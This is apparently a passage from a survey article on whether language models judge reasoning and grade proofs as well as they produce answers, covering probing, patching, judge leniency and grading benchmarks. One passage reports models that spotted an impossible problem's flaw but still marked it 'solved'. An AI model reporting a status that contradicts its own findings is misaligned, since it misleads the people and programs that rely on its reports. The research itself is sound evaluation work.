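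The groups also contain different proportions of each flaw. If GPT-oss-20B's rejection rates for each flaw hold across the whole collection, circular arguments make up about 42 per cent of group C but 4 per cent of group B. Shuffled solutions make up about 10 per cent of group C and 46 per cent of group B. The probe therefore had few examples of circular arguments, the flaw that fooled the model most often.

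The researchers trained further probes at ten points along the chain of thought to track how the judgement developed. For GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that a solution was sound stayed near 1 for group A and near 0 for group C. For group B, it started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

The end of that climb is unsurprising, since the model accepted every solution in group B. The start is more informative. The probe's average output there already separated the solutions the model would rightly accept from those it would rightly reject, but it favoured neither verdict on the flawed solutions the model would accept. The model then moved towards the wrong verdict on these as it wrote its chain of thought. The climb doesn't show that writing a chain of thought makes judgements worse overall, because group B leaves out every flawed solution that the model correctly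 rejected.

### What changing the answer proves

In the patching experiment, Sun and colleagues took solutions from group B and added 1 to each whole-number answer. They saved the activations at the changed answer, then inserted them while the model read the original solution. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from "correct" to "incorrect". The last column shows the results of patching only the layer where the probes had been most accurate.

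| Model | Answer changed in the text | Answer patched at all layers | Answer patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Since the reasoning steps were identical, the activations at the answer must have caused the flips. Patching all layers is almost the same as editing the answer, which explains why the first two columns are so similar. The one-layer patch also shows that some of the answer's influence passes through a layer where probes can read the model's judgement. After the all-layer patch, the probe's estimate fell during the chain of thought instead of rising.

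A flipped verdict doesn't mean the model found the original flaw. In one case, a student "simplified" an algebraic expression by invoking grand principles without doing any calculation. GPT-oss-20B called this verbose but essentially correct. After the patch, it worked out that the first coefficient should be 21, took the student's to be 22, and rejected the solution for that. In a problem about a fundraiser, the patch changed the answer from 9 hours to 10, but the model still accepted the solution and called the answer correct.

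Many of the mistaken acceptances depended on the solution having the right answer, but a right answer was not always enough to fool a model. Every VAIR solution has a right answer, yet GPT-oss-20B caught nearly all the circular arguments and few of the shuffled solutions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer and the type of flaw jointly affect whether a model accepts a solution. Among solutions that had fooled a model, patching flipped between 40 and 67 per cent of verdicts, depending on the flaw, but the differences between flaws were not statistically significant.

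These experiments need access to a model's activations, so they leave out closed models such as GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Those models make similar mistakes, but the causes could be different.

### How a true conclusion affects judgements of validity

The conclusion also influences models outside mathematics. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten open models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. One of their invalid arguments has a true conclusion: no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, therefore some dogs are canines.

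Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 98 per cent of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 67.5 per cent of invalid arguments with true conclusions. People show the same bias, which is called belief bias.

To look for a cause, the researchers averaged the model's activations just before it called an argument valid and subtracted the average just before it called one invalid. The difference is a direction in activation space. They calculated a second direction from single statements that the model called true or false. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two main models. The validity direction was nearly unrelated to one separating harmless requests from harmful ones, so its overlap with truth doesn't seem to be a general sign of approval.

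Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and the bias was stronger in models whose truth and validity directions were more alike. The models apparently have some representation of validity, but it isn't separate enough from their representation of truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a correction that separated the two representations, and it reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

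A chain of thought also reduced the bias. The researchers measured how much more accurate a model was when the truth of the conclusion pointed to the right verdict than when it pointed to the wrong one. With a chain of thought, this gap fell from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. A chain of thought may help with syllogisms because a model can work through the form of an argument without considering whether its conclusion is true. But when a model works through a mathematics problem, it often arrives at the student's answer, which gives it another reason to accept the solution.

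### Is the information missing or unused?

Sun and colleagues trained another probe on all three groups, so its training data also included flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This probe gives better evidence about what the activations contain, because the true label and the model's verdict no longer always match. For each flaw, the table compares the share of solutions that the model rejected with the share that the probe classified as flawed.

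| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model / probe | Qwen3-4B: model / probe | Qwen3-235B: model / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100% / 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |

The difference is largest for shuffled steps. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have recognised at least 79 per cent of the shuffled solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, even if it also recognised every one that the model rejected. Elsewhere, Sun and colleagues say a linear probe can't separate group B from sound solutions, because a probe trained on all the groups scored close to chance on it. That can't be right for shuffled solutions, though the overall score could still be close to chance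 if the probe failed on most of the others.

However, a model can register that the steps are in an odd order without registering a flaw. A shuffled solution often ends with one of its early steps, and a probe could detect that at the last token. The model might represent the same fact but treat it as a matter of presentation, as GPT-5.4 did with one shuffled solution. It would then have the information but apply a more lenient standard than the rubric.

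The probe did better than the model's verdicts on missing steps, though it still overlooked 30 to 43 per cent of the flawed solutions, and about as well as the verdicts on missing premises. Sun and colleagues interpret the second result to mean that the model did not detect the missing premise. That is the simplest explanation, but the model could hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

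Small models provide further evidence of unused information. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write solutions and asked the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to score them from 1 to 5 on qualities including logicality, meaning that each step follows valid rules. Small models then judged the same solutions in writing, and the researchers used probes on the small models' activations to try to predict whether DeepSeek-V3's score was at least 4.

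When Qwen3-1.7B judged in writing whether solutions to MATH problems were logical, its F1 score was 51.3, compared with 83.7 for the probe. This version of F1 averages over good and bad solutions, and calling every solution bad would score about 45. RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers trained on the same scores as the probe, did no better than about 45. The probe's success therefore seems to depend on information already in Qwen3-1.7B's activations.

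However, the probe learned to match DeepSeek-V3's judgments rather than those of human experts. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates solutions with correct answers, a probe that imitates it will too. The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on MATH solutions scored 27.2 for logicality on the easier GSM8K problems, compared with 72.8 for one trained on GSM8K. Much of what the MATH probe learned was evidently specific to that dataset.

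Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating takes much less capacity than generating, but they compared two ways of getting a judgement from the same model. The comparison suggests that a small model's activations can support better verdicts than the ones it writes. It doesn't test whether judging a solution takes less ability than producing one.

### Losing the judgement on the way to the verdict

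A model that has formed a judgement still has to express it in the form the prompt requires. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether they were similar.

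The researchers used an approximate form of patching to find which parts of five open models most affected their ratings and their yes-or-no verdicts. Both relied on a shared set of parts in the middle and later layers, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator, and then on separate parts near the output. Switching off the shared parts severely degraded the ratings. In four of the five models, it hurt performance on nearly every test of factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random parts did.

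Feldhus and colleagues then copied the shared parts' activations from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have led to a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99 per cent of verdicts on three of the five tasks. Results in other models varied greatly. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped 96.8 per cent of verdicts on whether sentences had similar meanings, but only 0.7 per cent on whether one sentence followed from another. They attribute the failures to the parts near the output, but acknowledge that the shared parts might represent a judgement differently in each format.

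The four open models that Sun and colleagues examined were much worse at evaluating reasoning than at solving problems, both when they gave grades from 0 to 3 and when they chose between "correct" and "incorrect", so the grading format can't explain all of the failures on VAIR.

Instructions may also affect a model's verdict more than they affect how it reads the text it is judging. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, by Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), uses "production" for writing any output, including a verdict, and "processing" for reading the input. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a text was grammatical or made sense. They put the instructions before or after the text, or replaced them with examples, and used probes to look for the correct verdict inside the models.

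Probe accuracy on the text tokens varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way, compared with 2.2 points on the output tokens. Only probe accuracy on the output tokens correlated strongly with the models' performance. When Waldis and colleagues stopped the instructions from influencing how the model read the text but still let them influence the output, performance fell by only 4 points.

Also blocking the instructions from influencing the output cut performance by 58 points, to roughly 8 per cent. Random yes-or-no answers would have been right about half the time, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form. That part of the experiment therefore reveals little about how the models judged solutions. The rest suggests that telling a judge model to be strict may make it more likely to reject solutions without making it detect more flaws as it reads.

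### A check that comes too early

A model can also compute the information it needs too late to use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to check solutions to problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. A flawed solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The models often caught these errors because the two results didn't match. When the conclusion repeated the error, giving Jane 16 apples, all four models struggled. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart accurately in only about 12 per cent of pairs. Yet all the models could predict the right sum every time.

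The researchers traced the check to "consistency heads", parts of the attention calculation that respond when the digits of two numbers match. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. The model had therefore checked that the two 16s matched before it computed the correct sum, 13.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe that the model had information it wasn't using, because its verdicts improved once the information reached the checking layers.

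The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and gave their verdicts without a chain of thought. A reasoning model can avoid the problem by writing "5 + 8 = 13" before it judges, because the 13 is then part of the text that the early layers process. But this is the solve-and-compare method, which would not reveal the flaw in solution B to the pens problem.

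## Do models ever judge better than they produce?

Some models judge better than they produce, especially weaker models and especially on tasks where a good response has to raise an objection that nobody asked for. Some studies find the opposite, and several of the differences come from how the researchers scored judging and producing. Most of this work tests whether a model can recognise a right answer or a fitting sentence, which is narrower than evaluating reasoning.

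### The paradox of 2023

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI models can create things they do not understand. In its selective tests of understanding, a model picks the right response from several candidates, on a task where it can also write its own. In its interrogative tests, a model answers questions about something a model has produced. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

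The hypothesis compares models with people:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is how well someone produces responses to task t, u is how well they understand such responses, and ε is a margin. Under the hypothesis, if a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person should be clearly better at telling good summaries from bad ones. A model could therefore select better than it produces and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people select better than the model does. This happened with images, where the selecting models scored higher than the image generator but lower than people.

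On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced better responses than people but was worse than people at selecting the right one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of the datasets. Selection accuracy depended heavily on what the wrong options were. On one summarising task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

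*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the same models answer questions and grade answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions and graded other models' answers, including those of the weaker Vicuna-13b. The researchers marked all the answers by hand. In the table, the first column of figures shows how often each model answered correctly, and the others show how often its verdicts were right. The last row, calculated from the models' own accuracy, shows how often a judge would be right if it accepted every answer.

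| Judge | Own answers | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |
| Accepts everything | – | 79% | 88% | 66% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were worse at judging than at answering, mostly because they misjudged Vicuna-13b's answers. PaLM-2 scored higher at judging, with an average of 70 per cent against 66 for its own answers, but it would have averaged 71 by accepting every answer, and it came close to accepting them all. On questions that PaLM-2 had answered correctly itself, it accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 accepted 118 of 578. The comparison with the last row is approximate because the judging scores leave out verdicts of "I don't know".

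In their December 2023 experiments, Oh and colleagues told the judges to give only a verdict. Reasoning models now write a long chain of thought first. The ones Sun and colleagues tested rejected nearly all wrong answers to mathematics problems, although many still accepted VAIR solutions. But *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, which covers multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, finds that models are still often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions.

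### Does answering well predict judging well?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks, including exam questions, school arithmetic and creative writing. Each model answered the questions and then judged answers from three generally weaker models. Models that answered better also tended to judge better. According to Lin and colleagues, *JudgeBench* (2025), a test for judge models, had already reported a strong correlation of this kind.

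The link was much weaker within a single model. Lin and colleagues asked whether a model that answers a particular question correctly is also more likely to judge someone else's answer to it correctly. A simple correlation would be misleading, because on an easy question the other model is probably right too, and judges are better at approving right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was right:

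r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

G records whether the judge answered the question correctly itself, J records whether its verdict was right, and A records whether the answer it judged was right. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between G and J, 0.5 between G and A, and 0.6 between J and A. The partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, is then (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.29, so much of the apparent link between G and J came from A.

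The main results cover 33 combinations of model and dataset. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. All 11 judges were too lenient, and on average the share of answers they marked correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

These results are consistent with the correlation reported for *JudgeBench*. A better model is usually better in both roles, but whether it answers a particular question correctly only weakly predicts whether it judges an answer to that question correctly. Some of the figures are also low because several models answered almost every arithmetic question correctly, which left few failures to correlate with their judgments.

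The link between solving a problem and assessing solutions to it looks stronger when the judge has to assess individual steps. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), GPT-5's step-level assessments on MATH were right for 70.5 per cent of the problems it had solved and 24.6 per cent of those it had not. On GSM8K the figures were 50.2 and 16.1 per cent. Part of this difference may arise because problems that are hard to solve are also hard to assess.

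Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The average partial correlation rose by about 0.35, and 22 of the 33 correlations then exceeded 0.5. Adding the reference builds solve and compare into the prompt, so it naturally ties the verdict to the judge's own answer. On the exam questions, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than about half correctly, since a wrong reference leads the judge to reject right answers.

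### When models check their own answers

A model judging answers to trivia questions may fail simply because it doesn't know the answer. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) reduced this problem by supplying a passage that contained all the information needed. Two models answered questions about the passage and then judged their own answers. They answered more accurately than they judged on three of the four datasets. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from the passage.

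Comparing these accuracies is less straightforward than it looks. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, accepts a share a of its right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones, then

judging accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

A model that accepts every answer has a = 1 and r = 0, so its judging accuracy is p. If the reported scores are plain accuracies, the models would have done better on three datasets by accepting every answer.

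The formula also makes judging look better relative to production on hard datasets. If a model accepts 90 per cent of right answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones, its judging accuracy is 88 per cent when it answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly, slightly below its production accuracy. When it answers only 40 per cent correctly, its judging accuracy is 78 per cent, almost double its production accuracy. MuSiQue may therefore be an exception because the models judged better there, or only because they answered worse.

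Bandyopadhyay also analysed the models' attention and found that they attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and hardly attended to the answer they were judging. This fits the idea that they judged superficially, but it does not prove that low attention caused the wrong verdicts.

Training the models further to produce answers made them accept too many answers when judging, and training them to judge made them worse at producing. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports instead that training models to check their own answers improves production, but it also finds that training only in production does little for judging and sometimes harms it.

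A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. For *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ten models carried out 12 kinds of task involving 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule, and then checked their own results. In one task, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to answer the new question. Two random choices agree more often on some tasks than on others, so the researchers adjusted the agreement rate C for the rate c expected by chance:

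adjusted agreement = (C − c) / (1 − c)

Models averaged 0.89 when they judged whether their own examples of a concept were valid, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance, when they judged correct answers they had written with deliberately incomplete rationales.

A further test used mistakes that language models had made in medical cases and that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. An extra 0.1 of adjusted agreement went with about 12 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake (fitted coefficient 1.116).

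That association comes from comparing only ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement as accuracy, because a model that makes a mistake and then approves it counts as consistent. Leniency can also raise the consistency score, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated leniency from a stable grasp of the concept.

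### Where judging comes out ahead

Some of the clearest results in favour of judging concern language use. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models, although only three of them on the first of these tasks:

- In the first task, a question contains a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" The producer should challenge the assumption, and the judge has to say whether a response did so.
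- In the second, the producer chooses the more suitable of two words, such as "the" rather than "a" before "sun". The judge decides whether a sentence containing one of them is appropriate.
- In the third, the producer fills in a colour so that a conclusion follows from some statements. The judge decides whether a completed conclusion follows.

On the first task, Mistral-7B challenged the false assumption in only 2 per cent of its responses to one dataset, but judged just over 30 per cent of responses correctly. This gap may not mean that the model judges better than it produces, because the judge chose among three labels and guessing would have been right a third of the time. The prompt also told the judge what the false assumption was, while the producer had to notice it.

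The word-choice task is fairer because both roles involve a choice between two options. The open model Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge than as a producer, and several other open models were also much more accurate as judges. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word as producers, so they could not score higher as judges, and their judging accuracy was 14 and 18 points lower, respectively.

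On the colour task, several open models judged better than they produced, but GPT-4.1 was 28 points better at producing and GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5 per cent as a judge, but that score is almost no evidence about its logic, because 95 per cent of its verdicts broke the required format and the researchers could not read them.

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, found a larger difference with faulty science questions. Their collection, FaultyScience, contains more than 15,000 questions from students, with flaws such as contradictions and missing information. They tried three prompts on 1,000 questions that two annotators had both labelled as faulty. One simply asked for an answer, another added that the model should report any issue that prevented one, and the third asked whether the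 question had such an issue. The models recognised these shares of the faults:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

One question asks for the F1 score of a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall, tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. GPT-4 put the precision and recall into the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly replied that the figures could not all be true. With 100 cases of each kind, 85 per cent recall means 15 missed positives, and 90 per cent precision means about 9 false alarms. That makes about 24 errors in 200 cases, so the accuracy would be about 88 per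 cent.

The last column of the table probably overstates how well the models judge. Every test question was faulty, so a model that always reported a fault would have scored 100 per cent, and the test did not measure how often these models would object to good questions. But a second experiment suggests that at least one of them could detect faults it did not report when answering. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own answers and verdicts. When asked only to answer, it then recognised 67.8 per cent of the faults, up from 10.8, and lost almost no accuracy on two ordinary reasoning tests. A model that had learned to object to everything would have failed those tests.

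*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* pairs each of 30 impossible problems with a solvable twin as a control. The models had to report either "solved" or "cannot solve", and they were not warned about flaws. Three of the 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Better solvers did not always reject more of them. On a separate set of 25 problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the impossible problems and GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

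Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed a total of 12 times to reject an impossible problem. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". A program that read only this status would have missed the objection, which was clear in the text. Most of the cases involved beams with a contradictory gauge reading, like the one described earlier, and ignoring the reading is a natural way to fix the problem.

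When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" on the report form and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 with the original form in the same round of tests. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30, but it also solved fewer of the solvable twins, 19 instead of 24, so the new form did more than reveal a hidden ability.

### Which differences survive a fair comparison

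The next table sorts the main comparisons by task, whose work the model judged, and what help it received. It includes Sun and colleagues' results on VAIR because theirs is the only test here in which models evaluate the reasoning behind a right answer.

| Study and task | Whose work | What the judge receives | Which role did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues: trivia | Other models' answers | A rubric the judge wrote | Production, except for PaLM-2 |
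| Bandyopadhyay: questions about a passage | The model's own answers | The passage | Production on three of four datasets |
| Sieker and Zarrieß: false assumptions | Models' responses | The false assumption, spelled out | Mostly judging |
| Sieker and Zarrieß: word choice | Prepared sentences | The same context as the producer | Judging for most models, production for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
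| Ahn and colleagues: faulty questions | Students' questions | A direct question about faults | Judging |
| Sun and colleagues: VAIR | Altered solutions | A rubric and graded examples | Production |

The task alone doesn't explain the pattern, since on the same word-choice test some models do better at judging and others at producing. The information given to the judge explains more. In the two rows where judging has its largest lead across all the models tested, the judge's prompt either states the flaw or asks the model to look for one, and the producer gets no such help. Those results show that models often fail to raise an objection they could have recognised, but not that recognising it would be easier if both roles had the same information.

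The result can also depend on whose work the model judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write new flawed answers for 200 test items, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. All seven judges did worse on the new answers, by an average of 17.8 percentage points, even though GPT-4o had rated the old and new flaws as about equally subtle. A drop that large could reverse a finding that a model judges better than it produces. A model may also favour its own work when judging it.

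Chance levels matter most for weaker models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5 per cent of them, but it found the mistake in 91.4 per cent of solutions with an error in the first step. It also confirmed 76 per cent of correct solutions even though the student insisted they were wrong. The two judging scores average about 84 per cent, well above its solving score.

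But a judge that always objected to the first step, or always approved, would average 50 per cent, while guessing would solve almost none of the problems. The chance adjustment from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* lowers the judging score to about 67 per cent and removes nearly all of the lead. This comparison is still rough, because the solutions with errors covered only 163 of the problems and the student's pressure probably lowered the judging score on correct solutions.

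The same study shows that leniency depends on how someone asks for a verdict. When the student demanded to hear about a mistake, GLM-5.3-Flash rejected correct solutions to half of the problems it had solved itself, while Gemini 4 Argon did so for 1.6 per cent. Apostolakis and colleagues did not test correct solutions with a neutral question, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to doubt correct work. Judges in several of the other studies accept too readily, but this kind of pressure can lead some judges to reject correct work.

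The most robust finding is that a model's success in one role poorly predicts its success in the other on the same item. Lin and colleagues found this after controlling for whether the judged answer was right. The pattern is even clearer in the word-choice task, where GPT-4o produced the right word for 64 per cent of the items it judged correctly and for all of the items it judged wrongly. Several open models were also better at judging than producing in that task, and this advantage is real because both roles had the same context and the same odds of guessing right. None of the studies that found models better at judging tested whether a model can reject bad reasoning for a right answer, so they do not conflict with the failures on VAIR.

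## How well do models grade students' work and mathematical proofs?

When given a correct solution for comparison, several models agree with experts about 85 per cent of the time on whether a competition proof should pass. They are much less reliable at deciding how many marks a piece of work should get, especially when a student wrote it. Grading differs from VAIR, where every solution has a right answer and a planted flaw, because an examiner has to assess whatever people write and decide how much credit a partly correct attempt deserves.

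### Students' exam answers

*RealMath-Eval* contains 224 handwritten answers by high-school students in real exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. The researchers transcribed and translated the answers, and experts marked them step by step. For comparison, language models of varying ability wrote 224 solutions to the same problems while role-playing as students, which experts marked in the same way. Four judge models were then given the reference answer and marking scheme, and analysed each solution in both sets before scoring it.

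One measure of a judge's accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its scores and the experts'. If a judge is exactly right on two answers, one point off on a third and three points off on a fourth, the mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. A second measure is the share of answers on which the judge is at least two points off, which typically means it missed an important step or gave credit for one that wasn't there.

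| Judge | Squared error, students | Squared error, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four judges did worse on the students' answers, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was poor at both.

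Vague marking schemes don't explain these errors. A second person marked 50 of the student answers, gave the same score as the first expert on 82 per cent of them, and was never two points off. If the second marker had been two points off as often as Gemini 3 Pro was, we would expect about 14 such cases in the 50.

The researchers also examined 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off. In 26, the model misjudged how heavily to penalise a mistake, often giving partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied. In another 20, it was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout. Telling the model to verify the work before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7 to 34.8 per cent.

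### Are students' mistakes less predictable?

The researchers suggest that judges struggle with student work because people make less predictable mistakes than models do. To measure this, they divided passages containing errors into steps and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, predict the next token after each step. They looked at the probabilities it gave to the tokens in the step that actually followed, and kept the highest one in each passage. This value averaged 0.11 for passages written by students and 0.33 for those written by models.

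This measure favours wordy writers, because a longer step contains more tokens and is more likely to include one that the model predicts. But perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, supported the same conclusion. The researchers also converted each error into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The models' errors were tightly clustered, while the students' were more spread out.

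Untidy presentation seems to contribute less to grading errors. When the researchers rewrote 72 misgraded answers in a standard format without changing the logic, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were still off by at least two points on 88.9 per cent of them.

Students' errors are harder to predict and judges grade them less accurately, but these experiments don't show that the unpredictability causes the worse grading. Transcribing and translating handwritten work may have added some difficulty, although the researchers removed answers where they saw serious transcription problems. When Gemini 3 Pro's grades were far off, they were often too generous. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because a judge that just marked down unusual writing would be too harsh.

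### What a marking scheme adds

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, since the question already states what the solver must prove. To study how well models grade proofs, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues built ProofBench, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). It contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 problems from six major competitions. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

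Each problem has a marking scheme that divides the points among stages of the proof. For one problem about polynomials, a solver gets 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later stages. A proof whose final lemma is flawed can get at most 5 of the 7 points.

Ma and colleagues varied what the judge received. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, the best judge overall:

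| Help given to o3 | Average error | Within one point of the expert | Average over-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 points | 49.5% | 0.92 points |
| Reference solution | 1.33 points | 65.3% | 0.48 points |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 points | 72.8% | −0.38 points |
| Both | 0.96 points | 76.5% | −0.01 points |

Without help, o3 particularly overrated bad proofs, giving those in the 0 to 2 range an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave good proofs lower scores than it did with help. Ma and colleagues conclude that, without help, o3 had trouble judging how far a proof had progressed towards a solution.

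The marking scheme may also help by showing the standard the experts applied. When the researchers replaced it with another automatically written scheme for the same problem, o3's scores agreed less with the experts' scores. Some of the improvement therefore comes from applying these experts' standard rather than from finding more mistakes.

The final system, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both kinds of help and takes the median score. Its average error is 0.93 points. The proofs it badly over-marked often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false.

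### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

A better grader can improve the proofs a system delivers, even if the model writing them stays the same. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. Each grader then selected one proof per problem as the best.

Experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader chose an average mark of 4.14 out of 7. The proofs chosen by a naive grader, which only labelled proofs correct or incorrect, averaged 2.48, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader therefore closed 78 per cent of the gap between the naive grader and perfect choice.

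The naive grader was at a disadvantage because it could not rank proofs within a category. If it labeled five proofs correct, it could not rank one worth 7 points above one worth 5. But the finer scale wasn't the only reason ProofGrader did better. A grader that used all eight marks without a reference solution or marking scheme also did significantly worse than ProofGrader.

This is a success for evaluation and an example of the generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measured, in which filtering a model's attempts raises their average quality. It is most useful for solved problems, because an open problem has no reference solution to give the grader. Developers can use it, for instance, to select good proofs to train on.

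### Leniency towards university proofs

For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed 0.9 to pass. The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. Seven judge models then marked the same proofs.

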